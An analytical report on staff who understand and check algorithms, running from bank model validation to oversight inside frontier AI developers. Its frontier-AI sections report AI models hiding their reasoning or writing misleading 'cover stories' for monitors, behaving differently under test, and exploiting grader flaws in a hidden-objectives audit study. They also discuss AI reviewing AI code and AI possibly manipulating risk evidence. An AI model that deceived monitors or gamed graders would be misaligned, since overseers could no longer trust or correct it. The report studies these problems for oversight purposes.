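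The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB supervises directly. Inspectors found over 5,800 deficiencies that needed correcting. About 30% were in the top two of four severity grades.

| Models investigated | Investigations with at least one high-severity finding |
|---|---|
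| Retail and small-business loans, probability of default | 67% |
| Retail and small-business loans, share of the loan lost in a default | 95% |
| Loans to larger companies and to banks, both estimates | 96% |
| Market risk, VaR method | About 60% |
| Risk that a trading partner defaults, validation and governance | 60% |

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions restricted or modified how a bank could use one. It estimated that these limits, and the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio (core equity divided by risk-weighted assets) would fall by 0.71 percentage points on average. The ECB (2021) explained that banks held more risk than they had estimated.

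One simple fault, which inspectors found in several investigations, was that banks calculated their average default rate the wrong way. EU rules require banks to average the yearly default rates, but these banks divided total defaults by the sum of the yearly numbers of borrowers, which gives more weight to years with more borrowers. Suppose a bank's loan book grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while defaults rise from 25 a year to 55. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%, but dividing all 280 defaults by 10,300, the sum of the yearly numbers of borrowers, gives 2.7%, because the later years had more borrowers and lower default rates. A validator who knew the rule could have found the error with simple arithmetic.

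The ECB also reviewed how 55 of the banks governed their credit models, using questionnaires, documents and short visits. It judged that most had adequate practices under the rules then in force, and made only 45 findings. Internal validation accounted for 14 of them, more than any other topic. The total is not directly comparable with the number of findings from the model investigations, since a bank has one validation policy and many models. But nearly every investigation of these banks' corporate loan models found a severe fault, while a supervisor that had relied on the documents alone would have thought most of the banks were in reasonable order.

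Not all of the findings count against the validators. Some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently before the ECB took over. When choosing credit models, the ECB also favoured large ones and those that seemed to perform poorly, sometimes because the bank's own validators or auditors had criticised them. The 5,800 findings therefore probably include faults that validators had reported and the bank had not fixed.

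A supervisor could tell these cases apart by asking each bank, before inspectors arrive, for a list of every fault its validators know about. An average investigation produced about 29 findings. If 20 of them were on the validators' list, the team was competent. If the bank had fixed none of those 20 in two years, the team had no authority. If only three were on the list, the validators missed most of the faults or were afraid to write them down.

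Some banks improved their models before inspectors came, and others withdrew requests to change theirs after realising the new model would not meet the rules. Those banks evidently had people who could find faults once an inspection was due.

### Approved models that understated risk

Researchers have also tested banks' models without examining how they work inside. In 2007 Germany began to let large banks set the capital they held against a loan using their own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank might estimate this chance for all its borrowers while the estimate affected its capital for only some of them.

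Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared different banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. If the banks had used actual default rates instead, the capital required for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans covered by approved models, so the people who set the rates seem to have known that the loans were risky.

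Existing borrowers' risk estimates did not change significantly when they moved to the new system, so it appears that nobody went through the files lowering them. The models underestimated defaults most for loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentive gradually affected how the models performed. An examiner who searched the minutes for an instruction to understate risk would probably not have found one.

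Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found a similar pattern in trading. They studied large banks in America, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, using a version of VaR that losses should exceed on one trading day in a hundred. A bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 such breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its portfolio. The banks averaged 0.09 per quarter in 2002–06 and 1.52 in 2007–09, although the average across all 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, close to the expected rate.

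Breaches also rose when banks were short of capital. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. The financial crisis could explain this link, because it both drained capital and made honest models fail. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. This gives a bank with four breaches a strong reason to be careful, but a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Differences in model quality are unlikely to explain such a sharp change between four breaches and five.

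*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that when several banks shared a loan, the banks with less capital reported lower risk. The effect was greater for large, risky or opaque loans.

Supervisors can use the same methods. Comparing two banks' estimates for one borrower requires no knowledge of either model, and counting breaches requires hardly any. For robo-advice, where there are no defaults to count, a regulator could send the same invented customer profile to ten firms and compare the portfolios they recommend. A large difference would show the regulator where to look, but not which firm was wrong. The comparison would miss a fault that all ten firms shared because they had bought the same software.

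### Self-assessments and signatures

An annual self-assessment, such as the one RTS 6 requires, costs little and covers every firm. What firms leave out can be revealing. In 2025, for example, the FCA found that some trading firms' assessments omitted whole parts of the regulation. Otherwise, the regulator mostly learns what the firm believes, or wants the regulator to believe. The assessment may be more useful years later, if a fault is discovered and an investigator wants to know what the firm had claimed.

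A signed attestation puts a person's name to the claim. The American market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule. In its order against Knight Capital, the SEC found the 2012 certificate defective because it stated only that Knight had processes in place to comply. A regulator could have spotted the evasive wording by reading the certificate. But a correctly worded certificate would not have revealed the forgotten code on the eighth server, because the chief executive did not know about it.

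Executives who have to sign usually ask their subordinates to sign first, and the subordinates ask theirs. This can help if the request eventually reaches someone who understands the algorithm and is allowed to refuse. That person's statement should be specific enough for the regulator to check, because a claim like "the model is subject to appropriate controls" is almost impossible to disprove. A validator could state, for example, that the model predicted 300 defaults on last year's loans and that 400 occurred.

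### A named executive

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine the executive responsible for that area, but only if they show that the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had voted to put the burden of proof on bankers, but it replaced that provision in 2016, before it took effect.

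One of the few fines under the regime concerned a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a supplier, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank obtained sufficient assurance of the supplier's readiness. The regulator did not have to prove that he misunderstood the software.

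No post in the regime is specifically for AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk, and the FCA maintained through 2025 that existing rules, including this regime, were enough for AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed in January 2026 and called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could harm consumers. An executive can take reasonable steps to check a credit scorecard by asking for an explanation of it, but the rules leave it unclear what steps would be reasonable for a language model that nobody can fully explain.

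In July 2025 the Treasury proposed a lighter regime. It would remove from statute the requirement for firms to certify each year that certain staff below the senior managers, including people who approve trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs. Regulators could then replace the requirement with something more flexible.

Personal liability can encourage ceremonial compliance, because minutes and reports are the easiest way to prove that an executive took reasonable steps. But it also gives comprehension staff some leverage, because an executive who ignores a written warning may have to explain why in an investigation. At Alder, the invented robo-advice firm, the expert's e-mail about the growth portfolio might have received a better answer if the head of product had been personally liable. The effect is probably modest while fines are rare, and it depends on someone noticing the fault.

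### Planting known faults

In a seeded-error test, someone secretly plants known faults in a model to see whether staff find them. Airports test screeners this way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The EU requires important financial firms to undergo simulated cyberattacks that most of their staff do not know about. None of the rules on algorithms described so far requires a similar test of the people who check models.

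Suppose a regulator plants 20 faults in copies of a bank's credit models over a year and mixes them into the validators' normal work. One copy calculates the default rate by the method that gave 2.7% instead of 3.1%, and another leaves a recession out of its data. The validators catch 14 of the 20 faults, a detection rate of 70%.

Twenty faults is a small sample. If the faults are independent and equally hard to find, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%. A team that caught only 10 could be just as good but less lucky. To estimate a rate of 70% to within five percentage points, the regulator would need about 320 faults, which is more than most validation teams could review in a year.

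But the regulator mainly wants to distinguish a working function from an empty one, and 20 faults are plenty for that. A team that catches only 20% of faults on average would have about one chance in 500,000 of finding 14 or more of the 20.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the validators found seven real faults in the same models, and catch real faults as often as planted ones, the models had about 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 real faults, and about three remain. If they catch real faults only half as often, the models had about 20, and about 13 remain.

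The lower rate may well be closer to the truth. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and some of the worst real faults come from assumptions that the builders, the validators and the regulator all share. The builders' own tests will also have removed the real faults that are easiest to find. Real faults are rarer than planted ones, too, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the model is opaque, the regulator may not know how to plant a realistic fault except by corrupting the training data.

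A regulator can make the test harder by using faults that inspectors have found at other banks. The ECB has thousands of these. The regulator should also choose the faults itself, because a bank could pick easy ones.

Finding a planted fault shows that validators are competent, but not that they have the authority to stop a model. JPMorgan's validators found deficiencies in the VaR model and approved it anyway. To test authority, the regulator could let the exercise run until the meeting that decides whether to launch the model, with one senior person ready to stop the launch if nobody else does. If the validators report a serious fault and the meeting still approves the model, their objections evidently have little influence on the decision.

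### What American examiners may criticise

A regulator's powers determine what it can do about an empty function, and two American agencies have just restricted theirs. A bank examiner's main tool is the "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism sent to the bank's board about a problem the bank must correct. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) limits when examiners may issue one. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

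Unless the bank has broken a banking law, the examiner must now identify an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or cause a loss to the deposit insurance fund. For lesser concerns, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. Harm to customers counts only if it involves a violation of law or also threatens the bank.

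Supporters of the rule argued that too many criticisms had concerned non-financial risks, and that bank staff were spending increasing time on examiners' demands. They have a point, since banks criticised for missing documents will mostly respond by producing more documents. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC said this did not match their supervisory experience. The agencies also argued that the new standard would have let examiners act before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable during 2022.

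An examiner can calculate how much a rise in interest rates would cost a bank, but it is much harder to show in advance what a poor validation team will cost. In January 2012 the fault at JPMorgan was a hurried approval, and no one could have estimated the damage. Even after its trading losses, the bank made a record profit that year, so its lawyers could have argued that the harm was not material. The outcome under the new rule is uncertain, because the agencies promise a lower threshold for large, complex banks and will look at their separate business lines.

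The rule discourages examiners from relying on evidence of how a validation function is structured, but it doesn't replace that with evidence of how well the function works. An examiner who planted 20 faults and saw the validators catch two would have excellent evidence that the function was empty, but would still have to argue that material harm was foreseeable. The agencies could fix this by accepting such a failed test as sufficient grounds for criticism at any bank whose capital or lending depends heavily on models.

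The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee is pressing regulators to drop these limits. Meanwhile, examiners are already asking more about AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top American regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions help a bank's own experts, because managers will need them to prepare the answers. American industrial plants kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators watched them closely, but a bank may care less about being watched if the examiner can only make an observation.

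## Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Banks and hospitals mostly rent their language models from the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These developers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The five conditions do not hold equally for these developers and the firms that deploy their models.

### What researchers can explain

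Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They look for patterns of activity in the network, called features, that match ideas people can name, and trace how these features affect one another and the output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations, then mapped the features that led to the answer. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and responded whenever a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, which means the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the answer Claude gave.

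The researchers also asked Claude how it had done the sum. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the map showed no sign of that method. A validator who relied on Claude's account would have approved a correct answer but misunderstood how the model reached it.

This is real understanding of a mechanism, but it covers very little of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a short prompt took a few hours. At three hours per prompt, one person working full time could trace about 600 a year, and a large bank could easily send a model that many in a minute.

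Developers disagree about how much to expect from such methods. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a popular technique for finding features did worse than much simpler detectors at spotting harmful requests, and cut back its work on the technique. Like a circuit breaker, a detector can respond to a problem without explaining it. Anthropic, however, used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's system card (2025), a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, interpretability is one part of a planned assessment that also relies on adversarial testing.

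Staff can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this may be getting less useful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, and that some hide it entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the field has no reliable way to align AI systems (make them behave as people intend) and has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

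Deployers understand even less. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts as a customer would, failed. Four teams and one planted fault are thin evidence, but a bank that rents a model has the same limited access as the fourth team, and its staff usually have other work besides studying the model.

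### How far testing fills the gap

For a developer, behavioural testing is a weak substitute for an explanation of how its model works. Customers use the model for tasks as varied as writing poetry and doing chemistry, and some failures, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would be too serious to tolerate. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so it relies instead on making a strong overall argument that the model is safe.

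Testing works better for many deployers, because they can choose a narrow use. Suppose a hospital uses a model it bought to turn doctors' dictation into discharge letters. Its staff compare 600 letters with the recordings and find a wrong dose in 12 of them, or 2%. The true rate is probably between about 1% and 3.5%. That is too high to ignore, so the hospital has a pharmacist check every dose before a letter goes out. The hospital can add this check even though nobody there knows why the model gets doses wrong.

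The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, and the supplier might not announce every change. The test also covers only what the staff compared, so if they checked only the doses, they won't notice that the model sometimes leaves out an allergy the doctor mentioned.

The deployer knows less about the model than the developer but often has an easier question to answer. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether the model writes good discharge letters, while the developer needs to know whether the model is safe whoever uses it. A deployer loses this advantage if it gives the model broad powers, such as handling any customer request and moving money.

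### Hiring cannot buy much more competence

Developers already employ many of the leading experts on their models, so a rule requiring them to hire one would change little. Their experts' assignments matter more. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance model capabilities to projects such as alignment. The number of experts at Anthropic stayed the same, so a regulator that only counted them would have missed the change.

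A hospital or bank, by contrast, would struggle to hire someone who knows the inside of a closed model, because nearly everyone who does works for its developer. A former employee would have a duty of confidentiality and would know only an older version. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that anyone can study them. But few hospitals employ a person who could, and that person would still face the limits that Anthropic's own researchers face. A deployer can hire people who know the task, design good tests and read the supplier's documents critically. These skills are useful, though they don't amount to knowledge of the model, and they are roughly what ASIC expects of a robo-advice firm that buys its software.

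Even developers are short of time to read their code. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Suppose a reviewer can read 300 lines of code an hour for eight hours, or 2,400 lines a day, which is optimistic for anyone who wants to understand them. A team that produces 100,000 lines a day would then need about 42 reviewers. In 2024, one reviewer could have kept up with 24 engineers who each wrote 100 lines a day. At 45 times that output, the same 24 engineers would produce 108,000 lines a day and need 45 reviewers, almost two for every engineer.

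Counting lines of code overstates the problem somewhat. Much machine-written code may be routine tests, or experiments that engineers throw away within a day. A sensible firm would also read the code that controls training more closely than the code for an internal dashboard. Still, no firm is likely to employ 45 people to read the code that 24 produce.

Google DeepMind may work in much the same way as Anthropic, although its figures look very different. AI wrote most of its production code too, but in October 2026 it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counted whether a person had any part in the change. An engineer who asks for a bug fix, sends back the first attempt and accepts the second has steered the change but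 may not have read it closely. The 88% therefore shows that people are still involved, but it is only an upper limit on how much of the code they understand, and the true share is probably well below it.

People also hand over work other than coding, including measuring how much of the work AI does. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share in building its next models, which Anthropic based on ratings by its own models.

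### When AI reviews AI

When there is too much code for people to review, the obvious solution is to have AI review it. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It calls this state "eyes on everything".

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the 100,000 lines and flags 2,000 for a person, who can read those and 400 more in a day. If there are ten serious faults and the AI reviewer flags nine, the person sees nine and the review appears successful, but the tenth is in the other 98,000 lines. If the person picks the 400 extra lines at random from those, the chance of including the faulty one is about 0.4%.

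This is far better than having one person read 2,400 lines and ignore the rest, which would find about one fault every four days on average. But the person now understands only what the AI reviewer flagged. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, it may fail to recognise the same kinds of fault in both roles, and the missed fault is likely to be one of these.

Compilers are only a partial precedent for relying on AI review. Programmers have relied for decades on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions that almost nobody reads, and this is widely accepted. But a compiler does one well-defined job, normally gives the same output for the same input, and has had millions of users looking for its mistakes. An AI reviewer makes judgements, and its developer may replace it in a few months.

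The seeded-error test suits AI reviewers better than human ones. An AI reviewer could work through hundreds of planted faults in an afternoon, and again after every update, which no validation team could manage. The developer would then know how often its reviewer catches the kinds of faults that people thought to plant.

Under such an arrangement, employees understand how the code is checked rather than the code itself. An employee could know the AI reviewer's detection rate, its typical mistakes and which parts of the system a person must always read, without being able to explain most of what the company runs. This can be a respectable form of competence, since senior managers have always relied on checks they did not perform. But it has little value if AI also designs the tests and writes up the results. Anthropic anticipates this problem and recommends that, when AI does much of the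 work behind a risk assessment, analysts consider the possibility that AI may have manipulated key evidence.

### Staff who doubt their own models

Employees at the leading developers do object. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

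An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither spokesperson disputed that employees had these doubts.

Mills gives no figure for "many", and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. They also spoke anonymously, which suggests that they did not feel entirely free to object, although employees who discuss unreleased products have other reasons to hide their names. Some of their colleagues have been more open. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn the public about AI, the company's alignment-science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios'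 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A bank's head of validation would be unlikely to say this about the bank's loans. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon also said he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He worried that competition could push even a careful company to accept more risk.

Anthropic's written protections for staff who raise concerns are better than those in most of the rules for financial firms. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, reports about the officer in charge of it also go to a board member, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. The protections are weaker against financial conflicts of interest. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who delays a model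 may lose money. Anthropic will not accept an external reviewer with a financial interest in the company, but its policy doesn't bar employees with such an interest from drafting the risk assessments. SR 11-7 called for validators to have no stake in whether a model passed.

Reviewers at a deployer have no stake in the supplier's success, which makes them more independent in one respect. But their own managers may have promised savings that depend on the model.

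### Who decided on the delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was meant to allow time to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

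Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" on a higher standard, so it is unclear who "we" were, though the ordinary procedure gives some indication. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial stake, usually hear of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies.

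The officer therefore has something close to a veto, more power than RG 255 or RTS 6 gives anyone. But the policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Everyone else on the safety staff can advise, comment and report breaches. They may well have persuaded Amodei to delay, but this procedure gave them no power to make him do so.

The trust's power is slower, because it works by electing most of the board. In return, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from an earlier version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees as a group have some formal power, but it does not help the few who have tested a model and want to stop it. Their best leverage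 is probably that they are hard to replace. If enough of them left, the company could not build the next model, and no bank validator has ever been in that position.

Mowshowitz had also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues during it, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. How Anthropic uses the six weeks may matter more. Better protection against theft, for example, would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without the delay.

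According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. This is a clearer example of real oversight because the company restricted a specific model after its staff found a specific danger. But both decisions depended on executives who were willing to listen. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

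A deployer's staff can have more authority, but over a smaller matter, their own organization's use of the model. A hospital can stop using the discharge-letter model immediately if it still has people who can write the letters. It cannot make the supplier fix the model, and it may have little choice about accepting the next version.

### Models that never leave the company

The public can at least try out a released model, but outsiders rely mostly on the developer for information about models it uses only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release the model and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions.

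Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic makes that determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 January and the company decides on 1 March that it is significantly riskier. The analysis is due by 31 March, so the model could spend three months writing training code for its successor before anyone outside the company reads about it.

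Anthropic may also remove sensitive details from the public version of a report. If the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic must get an outside review, but the company largely decides whether a report meets both conditions. A separate yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the basic problem with such reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

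Outside ratings cannot solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, but these grades are mainly evidence of structure. As eWeek points out, the index assesses policies, governance and disclosures and does not certify any model as safe.

Even the delay is hard to verify. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible if the pause was a lie that hundreds of employees could spot, but less so if Anthropic was describing an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause.

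Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, could answer such questions. They could look at the computing schedule, read the comments on a draft risk report and ask the sceptics what happened to their objections. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with some. The arrangement is voluntary and a few months old. An evaluator who spends years among the developers could also come to share their assumptions, as some of Boeing's engineers may have done.

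A regulator can check a deployer more easily than a developer, because it can test how the deployer uses a model without access to the model itself. It could send a bank's chatbot 200 invented complaints and see what happens to them. The OCC's November framework gives bank examiners questions to ask about such systems, but the examiners depend on the developer for information about the model.

In the table, the robo-adviser uses a short decision tree, and the bank has a statistical credit model and its own validators.

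| Condition | Rule-based robo-adviser | Bank credit model | Frontier developer | Frontier deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Holds: a reviewer can read every rule | Mostly holds, less so for machine learning | Holds for fragments of the model's behaviour | Fails for the model; testing can reveal error rates in a narrow use |
| Competence | Easy to hire, though a small firm may have only one such person | Holds at large banks | Leading experts, but more code than they can read | Can know its own use well, but not the model |
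| Independence | Weak if one person designs the tool and reviews the advice | Depends on pay and reporting lines | Some staff speak out, but many own shares | No stake in the supplier; possible pressure from managers |
| Authority | ASIC gives the expert no power to stop the tool | Validators can often block a model on paper, and sometimes in practice | Executives decide; most safety staff can only advise | Can stop using the model, but cannot change it |
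| Verifiability | Strong: a regulator can read the rules and send test customers | Good: a regulator can compare predictions with defaults | Weak for internal models, unless embedded evaluators prove effective | Good for the use, weak for the model |

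## Staff duties in frontier AI law and how they could be designed

The main laws on frontier AI do not require a developer to employ anyone who understands its models. They require documents, incident reports and, in one American state, outside audits. Some also protect employees who report dangers. The closest thing to a duty to understand AI is in the European Union's AI Act, and it falls mostly on deployers.

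### Human overseers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Article 14, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

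People can meet this standard even for an opaque model if they test it in a narrow use, as in the hospital discharge letter example. The duty also includes authority, which ASIC's robo-advice guidance does not give to the person who understands the algorithm. But neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the managers who want to use the system, or sets out how a regulator would check the overseer's understanding.

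These articles have little effect within a frontier developer. They cover a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system. Even then, the overseer usually works for the deployer and can stop only the deployer's use of the system. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when a developer's own staff may have the most to object to.

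The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the wording on overseers, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. But it postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well the overseers perform.

Article 4, on AI literacy, changed much more. Developers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and according to Osborne Clarke, a new sentence says they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Suppose a bank gives 500 employees a one-hour course and half of them fail the quiz at the end. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that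 the bank's staff knew too little, but now the bank can reply that it held the course.

The old duty was also soft, and it applied to a bakery with a chatbot as well as to a bank. But the new duty concerns effort rather than a result, and firms can much more easily make a show of effort.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU offers a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for a model's risks at every level of the company, and the Code describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient.

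In that arrangement, a board committee oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether all this is adequate. A similar separation of roles would have kept Roy Ranson from being both chief executive and appointed actuary at Equitable Life. Signatories may choose a different arrangement, but must then show that it works.

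The Code also commits signatories to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more here than in a bank, because a validator can test a credit scorecard on a laptop, but a safety team cannot test a frontier model without enough processors.

The people who test models for dangers need relevant expertise. The Code suggests a doctorate, three years' experience in the field or having designed a widely used test. Testers should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity. For most tests, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum. These are the most detailed staff rules in frontier AI, but they concern knowledge of a danger more than knowledge of the model. A virologist could qualify to test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon without knowing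 how a neural network works. The Code also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, which developers have to consider but don't have to fix.

On independence, the Code suggests signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. These are better evidence than an organisation chart. But they are only examples, so a company that ran no such survey could still claim to have met the commitment.

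### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws for large frontier developers, which they define as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not prescribe any, so its effect on staff is indirect. If a framework promises that a safety officer will approve every release, a company that skips this approval breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can also delete the promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may even discourage precise promises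 about staff, since a company can be penalized for breaking them.

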